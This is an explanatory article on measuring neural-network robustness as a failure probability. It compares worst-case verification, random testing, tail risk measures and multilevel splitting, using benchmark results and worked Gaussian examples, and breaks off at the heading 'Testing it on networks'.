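# Risk-based robustness evaluation of neural networks

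## What does it mean to measure robustness as a probability?

Risk-based robustness evaluation is a family of methods for testing neural networks. The tester specifies how likely each possible input is, then estimates the probability that the network fails on an input drawn from that distribution. Most of the difficulty comes from failures so rare that ordinary testing never finds them.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use neural networks in driving systems, medical imaging and aircraft guidance, where a rare error can kill. The central quantity in measuring robustness is the probability that a modelled system crosses a failure threshold, which comes from a branch of engineering called reliability analysis. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) defines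 this probability for any computer model that takes a lot of computation to run, in the same form that researchers use for neural networks.

### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one number per class. The class with the highest number is its prediction. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has ten classes, so a classifier for it returns ten numbers.

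A control policy takes a description of a situation and returns an action. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that does this for an unmanned aircraft. It takes the positions, orientations and velocities of two aircraft and returns one of five steering decisions, such as "hard left", meant to prevent a collision. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input, so failure may be a property of a whole flight rather than of any single output.

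Both kinds of network can fail on inputs that look harmless. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) shows four photographs of cars that a network classifies correctly, beside altered copies that the same network labels bird, frog, airplane and horse.

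"Gets it wrong" can mean three things, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) distinguish in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. The network's answer on the altered image can differ from its answer on the original image, from the original image's true label, or from the altered image's true label. A user would care about the third, but nobody has labelled the altered images. The first two definitions agree if the network was right about the original image, but they can differ if it was wrong. For example, a network that answers "frog" to everything never changes its answer, so it has no adversarial examples under the first definition, but under the second it fails on nearly every picture that is not of a frog.

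### The yes-or-no question

Formal verification means proving mathematically that no input in a given set violates a property, or finding one that does. Huang and colleagues did this for single images. They fixed a region around an image within which a person would see no change of class, and a family of manipulations such as scratches or shifts of camera angle. They then divided the region into finitely many steps and used an automated logic solver to search it exhaustively, layer by layer through the network. For the given region and manipulations, the search is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists.

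A network has worst-case robustness if it doesn't fail on any input in the allowed set, however unlikely that input is. Whether such a failure exists is a yes-or-no question. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists two related problems. One is to find the largest distance from the original image within which no adversarial example exists, and the other is to find the altered image that produces the greatest error. Both have numerical answers, but these still describe an extreme point and don't measure how often anyone would encounter it.

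Webb and colleagues criticized verification on two grounds. First, when a counterexample exists, the verdict "not robust" doesn't show how robust the network is. A network that fails on one input in a trillion gets the same verdict as one that fails on one in three. Second, when no counterexample exists, proving this can require more computation than anyone has. The problem is NP-hard, so there is unlikely to be an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and the verifiers of 2018 could not handle many of the networks then in use. Better tools may reduce the second problem but not the first.

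A network can be very robust to random noise and still fail under attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained networks, includes a network with standard training on CIFAR-10 that classifies 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly. Under the strongest attacks its accuracy is zero, meaning that the attacker finds a small change to every test image that makes the network misclassify it. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, the network is still right 97.64% of the time on the images it originally classified correctly. The results differ so much because an attacker uses the network's gradients to find failing inputs that random noise seldom produces.

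Whether the distance to the nearest counterexample matters more than how common counterexamples are depends on where the inputs come from. Webb and colleagues concede that distance may matter more against a capable adversary. Wang and colleagues give the opposite case, a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where different hospitals' equipment adds different random noise. They would rather have a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall than one that is perfectly robust on 80% of scans and often fooled by noise on the rest. This is a fair point about measurement, but the benchmark results suggest that developers may not often have to make that choice. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture against attacks, its score under uniform noise of radius 0.1 rose from 61.65% to 96.59%, though its ordinary accuracy fell to 83.83%.

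### Score, distribution, integral

The probabilistic framework of Webb and colleagues has three ingredients. The first is the system under test. The second is a severity score s(x), a number computed for each input x that says how close the system came to failing, with zero or above counting as a failure. The third is the input distribution p(x), the stated probability distribution from which test inputs come. Together they fix the failure probability:

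P = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx

Here X is a random input drawn from p, and 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 where the system fails and 0 elsewhere. The integral therefore adds up the probability of all the failing inputs.

For an image classifier, write z_i(x) for the output for class i and c for the correct class. The severity score is the largest rival output minus the output for the correct class:

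s(x) = max over i ≠ c of z_i(x) − z_c(x)

Suppose the correct class is "cat", with an output of 7.1, and the next highest output is 5.6, for "dog". The score is 5.6 − 7.1 = −1.5, so the network is correct by some margin. If noise changes the outputs to 6.4 and 6.2, the score is −0.2, and the network is still correct but close to failing. Once the two outputs are equal, the score is zero and the input counts as a failure.

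For the collision-avoidance network, Webb and colleagues use ten safety properties from the verification literature, each with its own score s. Suppose "hard left" would be dangerous in some configuration of the two aircraft, and the network picks the action with the highest output. Then s can be the output for "hard left" minus the highest output among the other four actions. For a policy judged over a whole flight, s could be the required separation between the aircraft minus the smallest separation that occurred. If the required separation is 500 metres and the smallest separation is 700 metres, the flight scores −200.

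A tester can choose among different scores s that give the same set of failing inputs, and therefore the same P. For example, multiplying s by ten or cubing it changes neither. But scores with the same failing set can differ in how well they rank the inputs that did not fail, and the search methods that make small probabilities measurable depend on that ranking. The framework has few other requirements. The tester must be able to compute s, which usually means running the network once, but does not need to know the network's internal structure.

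The choice of input distribution is more questionable. A common choice is uniform noise around an image, which makes every combination of pixel shifts up to some radius equally likely. Real noise may not follow this distribution, and the result depends on the one chosen, so a failure probability means little unless its distribution is stated. For the ordinarily trained network above, at the same nominal radius of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues measured probabilities of 61.65% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.24% under Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise.

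Even a failure probability of exactly zero does not quite prove that a network never fails. In a continuous space a single point has probability zero, so a network could fail at isolated points and still have P = 0. Webb and colleagues treat zero as the counterpart of formal verification but acknowledge this gap, which matters when an adversary can aim for an isolated point.

### Around one input, or over all of them

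The integral P gives either a local or a global failure probability, depending on the choice of p. If p covers only small perturbations of one image, P is a local failure probability, and 1 − P is the probabilistic robustness of that image, meaning the share of randomly perturbed copies on which the output stays correct or unchanged. If the tester first draws an image from all those the system will meet and then perturbs it, P is a global failure probability, which is the average of the local ones over all inputs.

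A high average can hide individual images on which the network is fragile. Zhang and colleagues' 97.64% is a mean over images. The network withstands at least 99% of the noise on 89.82% of the images, so roughly one correctly classified image in ten is noticeably fragile.

The score also depends on which images are averaged. This benchmark leaves out images that the network gets wrong before any noise is added. Scored this way, the attack-trained network looks better than the ordinary one at radius 0.03, with 99.63% against 97.64%. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy without noise reverses the order. The ordinary network is then right on about 93% of noisy images and the attack-trained one on about 84%, assuming that noise rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. The benchmark's scores are suited to judging how stable correct answers are, and the adjusted scores to estimating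 how often the deployed system will be wrong.

Global estimates are often easier to obtain than estimates for single inputs. Wang and colleagues found that a small group of fragile inputs usually dominates the average, so large relative errors on the robust inputs hardly matter, and one random perturbation per image is often enough. Estimation is harder for a single robust input, or for a system that almost never fails. To make a global estimate, the tester also has to know which inputs the system will receive in use, and in what proportions. Software engineers call this the operational profile, and obtaining it is a separate problem.

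### Two meanings of "risk"

Researchers in this field use "risk" in two senses. Huang and colleagues, describing the traditional view of a classifier's correctness, use it to mean the probability of misclassification under the input distribution. In statistics and decision theory, risk is expected loss, where loss measures how bad each outcome is. *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner et al., 2020) uses the second sense and averages a loss over both the natural inputs and their perturbations. If L(x, δ) is the damage caused by applying perturbation δ to input x, the risk is the expected value of L(x, δ).

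If every failure has a loss of 1 and every success a loss of 0, the expected loss equals the failure probability. With other losses, the two can rank systems differently. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that it is less harmful for a vision system to miss a pedestrian standing off the roadway than to miss one on a surface it has marked as drivable. The failure probability counts both mistakes equally, while the expected loss can reflect the difference if someone assigns numbers to the damage. The paper does not design such a loss function in detail. Both quantities average over all possible outcomes. Another option is to use tail averages, which cover only the worst fraction of outcomes.

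A probabilistic evaluation can include deliberate attacks if the tester can say how often they occur. One of the paper's examples is a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign.

### Where random testing runs out

The obvious way to estimate P is random testing, also called plain or naive Monte Carlo. The tester draws n independent inputs from the input distribution, runs the system on each, and divides the number of failures by n. The estimate is correct on average and its accuracy does not depend on the number of input dimensions, but the method works poorly when P is small.

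The standard deviation of the estimate is √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − P)/(nP))

When the failure probability P is small, 1 − P is close to 1, so the relative error of an estimate from n tests is about 1/√(nP), where nP is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which take about 100 million tests if the system fails once in a million inputs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* gives the general rule of 10^(r+2) samples for a probability of 10^−r. *SCARCE* (2026), on estimating rare failures in several kinds of system, gives a consistent figure of about ten million runs for a probability of one in 100,000.

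Whether random testing is practical depends on how long each test takes. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run five million random tests of an image classifier with some two million parameters. At that rate, 100 million tests take a tolerable 20 hours, but measuring a failure probability of one in a billion requires 100 billion tests, which would take more than two years. Newer hardware shortens both times, but each tenfold drop in the failure probability still requires ten times as many tests, and a test that runs a driving simulator or a real car takes far longer than one pass through a small network.

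Testers often see no failures, but they can still calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. If the true failure probability is P, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − P)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the largest P for which this chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − P)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n for large n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A million tests without a failure therefore support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure probability is below about three in a million. This calculation assumes that the tester fixed n beforehand, and tests with early stopping need a different one.

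This bound has had the most public attention in road safety. By the 3/n rule, confirming that a driver causes no more than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, gives the calculation for the American rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

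Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, would require a fleet to record about 96 deaths. At the assumed rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same hundred cars. This is the same 100-failure rule, because 100 failures give a standard deviation of about 10% and a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations either way.

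The national death rate has barely changed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an early estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, so the formula now requires about 272 million miles without a death. Driverless mileage has grown a great deal, and through June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, almost exactly the required distance. This does not complete the demonstration, because the formula requires miles without any death, whereas Waymo's comparison with human drivers counts deaths within a wider category, crashes with serious injury or worse. The national rate also covers freeways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes.

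The same mileage is enough to compare Waymo with human drivers on more common events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 crashes where 58 would be expected. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely, but they are enough to show that it is far below the human rate, if the benchmark is fair.

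### A test case with a known answer

With real systems nobody knows the true P, so it helps to have an artificial one where the answer is available in advance. Let the input be a list of independent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when the first number reaches 4.75. The severity score is then

s(x) = x₁ − 4.75

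and the failure probability is the area under the bell curve beyond 4.75, which is 1.02 in a million. The other coordinates have no effect on this value, however many there are.

A worst-case analysis of this system depends entirely on which inputs are allowed. The system is provably safe if every coordinate stays between −4 and 4, but not if the limits are widened to −5 and 5. The failure probability does not jump in this way, but it is sensitive to the assumed spread of the inputs. If the true standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability would be about 7.9 in a million, nearly eight times the estimate.

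Random testing estimates this probability poorly. With 10,000 draws, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 1%. If there are none, the 3/n upper bound is 300 in a million, about 300 times the true probability. Even a million draws will contain no failures more than a third of the time. The 10,000 draws still hold some information about the failure, which is lost if the tester only counts failures. The largest first coordinate among them will typically be near 3.8, which gives a severity score of about −0.95.

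## Which measure of risk should an evaluation report?

Testing a network produces one loss per input, and an evaluation has to summarize those losses in a few numbers. The failure probability is one of several measures that do this. Different measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can decide which network passes.

### The candidates

The distance to the nearest failure is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimate this distance for each image. They use a formal verifier to check whether any change up to a given size causes an error, then raise or lower the size to narrow down the distance. They report the whole distribution of distances, because accuracy at one fixed size of change can hide large differences between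 networks. Two networks may both withstand changes of up to 0.01 on 90% of images, yet one may fail at 0.011 and the other only at 0.05. The method worked well on small networks that classify handwritten digits, but verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions for convolutional networks that classify colour photographs or traffic signs. For larger networks, an attack gives an upper limit on the distance.

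The remaining measures start from the loss L on a random input. The worst-case loss is the largest value L can take. The expected loss, E[L], includes the failure probability as a special case.

A high quantile of the loss, which financiers call Value-at-Risk, marks where the bad tail begins. For a tail fraction ρ, it is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ:

VaR_ρ = min { u : P(L > u) ≤ ρ }

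With ρ = 0.05, at least 95% of inputs have a loss no greater than this number. The number does not depend on how large the losses are on the remaining inputs.

Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, does depend on them, because it is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of inputs. A convenient formula is

CVaR_ρ = min over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / ρ }

The best a is the quantile, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. Setting ρ = 1 gives the expected loss, and shrinking ρ towards zero gives the worst case.

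The entropic variant, EVaR, comes from a standard bound on tail probabilities, P(L ≥ u) ≤ E[e^(tL)] / e^(tu), which holds for every positive t. Setting the right-hand side equal to ρ, solving for u and choosing the t that makes u smallest gives

EVaR_ρ = min over t > 0 of (1/t) ln( E[e^(tL)] / ρ )

EVaR is never smaller than CVaR at the same ρ, and the exponential makes it very sensitive to the largest losses.

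Tail measures are of little use unless the loss reflects how severe each failure is. If every failure has a loss of 1 and every other outcome a loss of 0, CVaR_ρ equals P/ρ until it reaches 1, where P is the failure probability. It therefore ranks networks with P below ρ exactly as P does.

### Two networks, opposite rankings

Suppose network A has a loss of 1 on 1% of inputs, network B has a loss of 0.2 on 10% of inputs, and both have zero loss on the rest.

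| Measure | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any loss | 1% | 10% | A |
| Expected loss | 0.01 | 0.02 | A |
| Quantile, ρ = 5% | 0 | 0.2 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.2 | tie |
| EVaR, ρ = 5% | 0.77 | 0.2 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 0.2 | B |
| Worst-case loss | 1 | 0.2 | B |

A and B tie because A's worst 5% consists of 1% of inputs with a loss of 1 and 4% with no loss, which averages 0.2. With a larger tail fraction A has the lower CVaR, and with a smaller one B does. The failure probability also depends on the loss the tester chooses as the threshold for failure. If only losses of 0.5 or more count as failures, A fails on 1% of inputs and B never fails. Either A or B could have the shorter distance to the nearest failure, since the example doesn't specify where the bad inputs lie.

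If the losses correctly reflect how bad each outcome is, the expected loss already accounts for severity, and an operator who runs the system many times will lose less with A. Giving the tail extra weight then counts severity twice. The case for a tail measure is stronger when one very bad outcome would be ruinous, or when the tester suspects that the assigned losses understate the worst outcomes. The quantile is the hardest measure to defend on its own, because A's 5% quantile would still be zero if its loss on its bad inputs rose from 1 to 100.

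Averaging over a smaller tail fraction also requires more tests. With 10,000 random tests, the average over the worst 1% uses only 100 of them. The largest loss observed is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, however many tests are run.

### From random errors to the nearest error

Random errors and worst-case errors are more closely connected than the table suggests. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a flat decision boundary, with correct answers on one side and errors on the other. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance d, the error rate m is the probability that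 this number exceeds d. Therefore

m = 1 − Φ(d/σ), and d = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − m)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the quantile Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away.

This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but the noise has a typical length of σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with σ = 0.1 the noise has a length of about 39. The network can therefore be right on 99% of random changes of that length and still make an error on an input about 170 times closer to the original image. An attacker can move straight towards the boundary, while nearly all of the random noise is in directions that barely change the distance to it.

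Moving the boundary from 0.23 to 0.48 roughly doubles the distance and cuts the random error rate from 1% to about one in a million. Removing nearly all the random errors can therefore require only a modest gain in distance.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The network trained against attacks departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network misclassify a panda as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong class found "indri",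 a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong class is a poor guide to how far away the others are.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a weaker result for error regions of any shape. If the error rate on noisy copies of an image is m, at least half of those copies lie within σ Φ⁻¹(1 − m) of an error. This bound applies to the noisy copies, not the original image, but it assumes nothing about the network.

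Most images with Gaussian noise can be far from errors only if random errors are very rare. Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers on random and worst-case robustness are working on essentially the same problem. That seems right for pixel noise but too broad for other disturbances. Their attack-trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate on images with the most severe change of contrast, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. They also found an attack-trained digit classifier that withstood small changes better but did no better in noise.

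### Measures between the average and the worst case

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between the two extremes, the q-norm of the loss:

(E[L^q])^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the expected loss, and as q grows it approaches the worst case. In the example above, A has the lower value until q reaches about 1.4, and B does beyond that.

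Large values of q are hard to estimate, because a few rare, high losses make up most of the expectation. Rice and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly by taking a random walk of small steps, each accepted or rejected. Their walk starts with ordinary random perturbations and gradually shifts towards those with high losses. The geometric mean of the losses along the way estimates the norm. This was far more accurate than plain random sampling, but it is still hard to say what robustness at q = 10 means for a user.

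Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) made this objection in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and used a tail fraction instead. They required the network to be right on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the noisy copies of an image. Training directly on the corresponding quantile is difficult, so they minimised CVaR, the tightest convex upper bound on it. For each training image, their algorithm draws several noisy copies, adjusts the threshold *a* until roughly a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and updates the network using only the losses above it.

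They also gave a theoretical reason to stop short of the worst case. For a linear classifier and two Gaussian classes in n dimensions, requiring robustness to all but a fixed fraction ρ > 0 of perturbations reduces accuracy by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. With ρ = 0, the loss does not vanish. Much as in the noise calculation, this is because hardly any perturbations in a high-dimensional ball reach far towards the boundary, so excluding a tiny share of them excludes almost all the dangerous ones.

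For 88.55% of CIFAR-10 test images, the CVaR-trained network correctly classified at least 99% of each image's noisy copies. That share was 79.17% with ordinary training and 82.90% with the best attack-based method. Under attack, the CVaR-trained network correctly classified only 0.71% of images.

### How training methods rank

Later evidence reversed part of this ranking. Zhang and colleagues' PRBench benchmark compares 13 training methods on seven datasets and ten network designs, using 100 noisy copies of each test image. In the table, noise training means training on randomly perturbed images, and attack training means training on altered images found by following the network's gradients. The hybrid method searches for the failing image with the widest surrounding region of other failures and trains on that image. All figures are percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

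| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, strongest attacks | Right under noise, radius 0.03 | Right under noise, radius 0.12 | Images withstanding 99% of noise, radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 89.82 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 94.90 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 92.56 |
| Attack | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 98.01 |
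| Hybrid | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 98.24 |

Attack training beats both noise and CVaR training under every measure except accuracy on unaltered images. This fits the flat-boundary formula, in which a small increase in distance to the boundary removes most random errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods for random noise.

However, the three noise columns leave out images that the network got wrong before any noise was added. Robey and colleagues had counted all images, but the benchmark's developers considered this a potential inconsistency and changed it. Adjusting the last column for accuracy on unaltered images, as in the earlier comparison, gives about 89% for noise training, 85% for ordinary training, 83% for CVaR and 82% for attack training. Noise training then comes first, but CVaR is still behind ordinary training, whereas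 Robey and colleagues found it ahead.

Attack training does better than uniform-noise training at larger radii. At 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the same adjustment gives 80% for attack training and 66% for uniform-noise training. But this advantage disappears in the largest network tested, a pre-trained vision transformer with 307 million parameters, where the adjusted figures are about 89% for noise training, 87% for ordinary training and 86% for attack training. The claim that attack training brings robustness to noise "for free" therefore holds only for answers that were already correct.

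The last column is also less precise than its decimals suggest. With 100 noisy copies, an image on which the network truly fails 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of showing at most one failure and so passing the 99% test. Attack results depend on which attack is used. The CVaR-trained network scored 41.79% against a ten-step gradient attack, 33.45% against a twenty-step version, and zero against stronger ones. A tester who ran only the first attack would have reported considerable worst-case robustness for a network that had none.

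The methods also differ in training time and in how well their gains carry over to new images. On the benchmark's hardware, one pass through the training data took 3 seconds with noise training, 30 with attack training, 61 with CVaR and 160 with the hybrid. The score under noise at radius 0.03 was 11.4 percentage points higher on training images than on test images after attack training, compared with 4.8 points higher after noise training. An evaluation that reused training images would therefore overstate the robustness of attack-trained networks more than that of noise-trained ones.

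Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, tried to adapt attack training to random noise. Their method generates altered images by combining gradient steps with random noise, then gives less weight to those with the most extreme losses. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raised accuracy at a noise scale of 0.2 to 80.62%, from 77.03% with standard attack training, but lowered accuracy under a gradient attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. At a noise scale of 0.1, the gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point. So improving accuracy under random noise can reduce accuracy under attack, at least at large noise levels.

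Most of the change probably comes from the way the method generates altered images, not from the down-weighting. A version without the down-weighting scored 79.81% under noise and 32.15% under attack. At the suggested setting, an image with a loss of 10 still gets 99% of the weight of an image with no loss. Removing the weights lowered one network's score by 3 points on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, but made no difference on another.

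### Is the worst case too strict without an attacker?

Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for systems in benign environments, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold. He links worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety. In the benchmark, the attack-trained ResNet-18 misclassifies 16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5% for the ordinary one. This supports his argument, because a system that never meets an attacker would make about three times as many mistakes to gain protection it doesn't need.

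The best argument for worst-case guarantees is that testers seldom know which disturbances a system will meet. A guarantee that no change within some radius causes an error holds for every distribution of changes within that radius, while a failure probability holds for only one. The benchmark illustrates the danger of relying on a single distribution. At radius 0.12, the score of the network trained on uniform noise falls from 70.48% under uniform noise to 48.09% under Laplace noise, while the attack-trained network's score falls only from 94.85% to 91.29%. The protection from attack training has limits too, as the results on contrast show, because a large change of contrast lies far outside the radius the training covered.

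When there is no attacker, an evaluation should report the failure probability or expected loss as its main result, and add a tail average if losses vary in severity. An attack result is still a useful check when the distribution is uncertain, but requiring a good one for approval would often mean accepting more everyday errors. The attack result matters most where someone has a motive to cause failures.

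The disagreement is also narrower for systems that must fail very rarely. The experiments above tolerate errors on 1% to 10% of perturbations, which is far too many for most safety-critical uses. At a 1% failure rate, a network processing 30 camera images a second would make an error about every three seconds. If the noise is Gaussian and the decision boundary is roughly flat, reducing that rate to one in a billion requires the boundary to be six standard deviations from the input, so a strict limit on failure probability also requires a large distance to the boundary. The 100 noisy copies tested per image are too few to show whether real networks behave this way at such low rates.

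## How does multilevel splitting reach very rare failures?

Random testing throws away near misses like the one in the Gaussian example, whereas multilevel splitting uses them as starting points. The method writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, by passing through a series of rising severity levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1))

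If each factor is about one in ten, a modest number of tests is enough to estimate it. It is harder to obtain inputs that already meet the condition, because sampling from the input distribution almost never produces one at the later levels.

Webb and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on the transmission of particles. In early versions, the user had to place the levels by hand, which takes some knowledge of how the system behaves. Cérou and Guyader proposed an adaptive version for cases where that knowledge is missing in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (2007). Reliability engineers had developed a very similar method called subset simulation, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two names as synonyms. It also says that the algorithm should aim for the same fraction of survivors at every level, because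 the variance is lowest when all the factors are equal.

### The algorithm

The four main settings in Webb and colleagues' version are the number of inputs N, the surviving fraction ρ, the number of random-walk steps M, and a floor P_min. The running estimate starts at 1.

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute the severity score of each.
2. Sort the scores and set the new level at the score ranked ρN from the top, or at zero if that score is above zero. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is the 100th highest score.
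3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of inputs at or above the level.
4. Stop if the level is zero, and return the running estimate. Stop also if the estimate has fallen below P_min, and return zero.
5. Discard the inputs below the level, then copy survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
6. Move each input by M small random steps that never take it below the level, and go back to step 2.

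Webb and colleagues added the floor to the standard algorithm, which would otherwise run forever on a network with no failing inputs, with the levels approaching a maximum below zero. The running estimate can only fall, so the algorithm can safely stop once the estimate drops below any probability the tester cares about. A positive result comes with a set of failing inputs, which anyone can check by running the network on them.

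### How the copies move

After step 5, most of the inputs are duplicates, which add no information. They have to spread out until they resemble independent draws from the part of the input distribution above the current level. Drawing from that part directly isn't possible, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, needs only the relative probability of two points in it. This ratio is p(x′)/p(x), because the unknown total probability above the level cancels out.

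From the current input x, the algorithm proposes a nearby input x′, for instance by adding a little random noise. If x′ scores below the level, the walk stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

min(1, p(x′)/p(x))

This form assumes that a proposal from x to x′ is as likely as one from x′ to x. Otherwise, the ratio needs a correction factor.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the current level requires a first coordinate of at least 1.28, the current input's is 1.5, and the proposal changes only that coordinate. The walk rejects a proposal of 1.2, which is below the level. It always accepts 1.4, which is more probable than 1.5. For 1.7 the ratio is exp(−(1.7² − 1.5²)/2) = 0.73, so it accepts 73% of the time. Under uniform noise the ratio is 1 for every proposal within the noise limits, so the walk accepts all of those that are above the level.

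To see why this gives the right distribution, suppose input a is twice as probable as input b. The walk accepts every proposed move from b to a but only half of those from a to b. If twice as many walkers are at a as at b, equal numbers cross in each direction and the proportions stay the same. Walkers that start in other proportions approach this 2:1 ratio, provided they can reach every part of the region and have enough steps.

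The walk accepts nearly all very short steps, but they barely move the walker. It rejects most long steps because they land below the level. Webb and colleagues therefore adjust each walker's step length to keep its acceptance rate near 23.4%, a figure from the theory of random walks in many dimensions. They halve the length when the rate is lower and raise it by 2% when it is higher.

### Six levels to one in a million

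With ρ = 0.1, an ideal run on the Gaussian example passes through these levels:

| Level | First coordinate at least | Severity score | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | −3.47 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | −2.42 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | −1.66 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | −1.03 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.26 | −0.49 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0 | 0.000001 |

The answer is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The exact value is 1.02 in a million, because the last fraction is 0.102, which the table rounds to 0.1.

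If all the samples were independent, each measured fraction would have a relative variance of (1 − ρ)/(ρN). With N = 1,000 this is 0.009, which gives a relative error of about 9.5% per level. Over six levels the variances add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the final estimate is √0.054, or about 23%. Random testing would need about 18 million draws to reach the same error.

Every random-walk step also requires a run of the network, so comparing 18 million draws with 6 × 1,000 understates the computation splitting needs. The estimate needs five rounds of moves, one between each pair of levels. If M = 1,000, the walks use five million runs, and random testing needs about 3.6 times as many runs as splitting. If M = 100 is enough, random testing needs about 36 times as many.

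The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a trillion takes 12 levels and 11 million runs at M = 1,000, with an ideal error of 33%. Random testing would need about nine trillion runs for the same precision, roughly 840,000 times as many.

A larger surviving fraction makes each level more precise but requires more levels. The number of levels is ln P / ln ρ, and both the cost and the variance grow in proportion to it. Their product is therefore proportional to

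(1 − ρ) / (ρ (ln ρ)²)

which is smallest near ρ = 0.2. The usual choice of 0.1 is only about 10% worse.

All these calculations assume perfect moves. Under that assumption, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is correct on average, however many inputs the algorithm replaces at each level. Real walks take finitely many steps from copied starting points, so the samples remain correlated. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* notes that few theoretical results cover that case, so experiments are the main way to find out how well the method works on neural networks.

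### Testing it on networks

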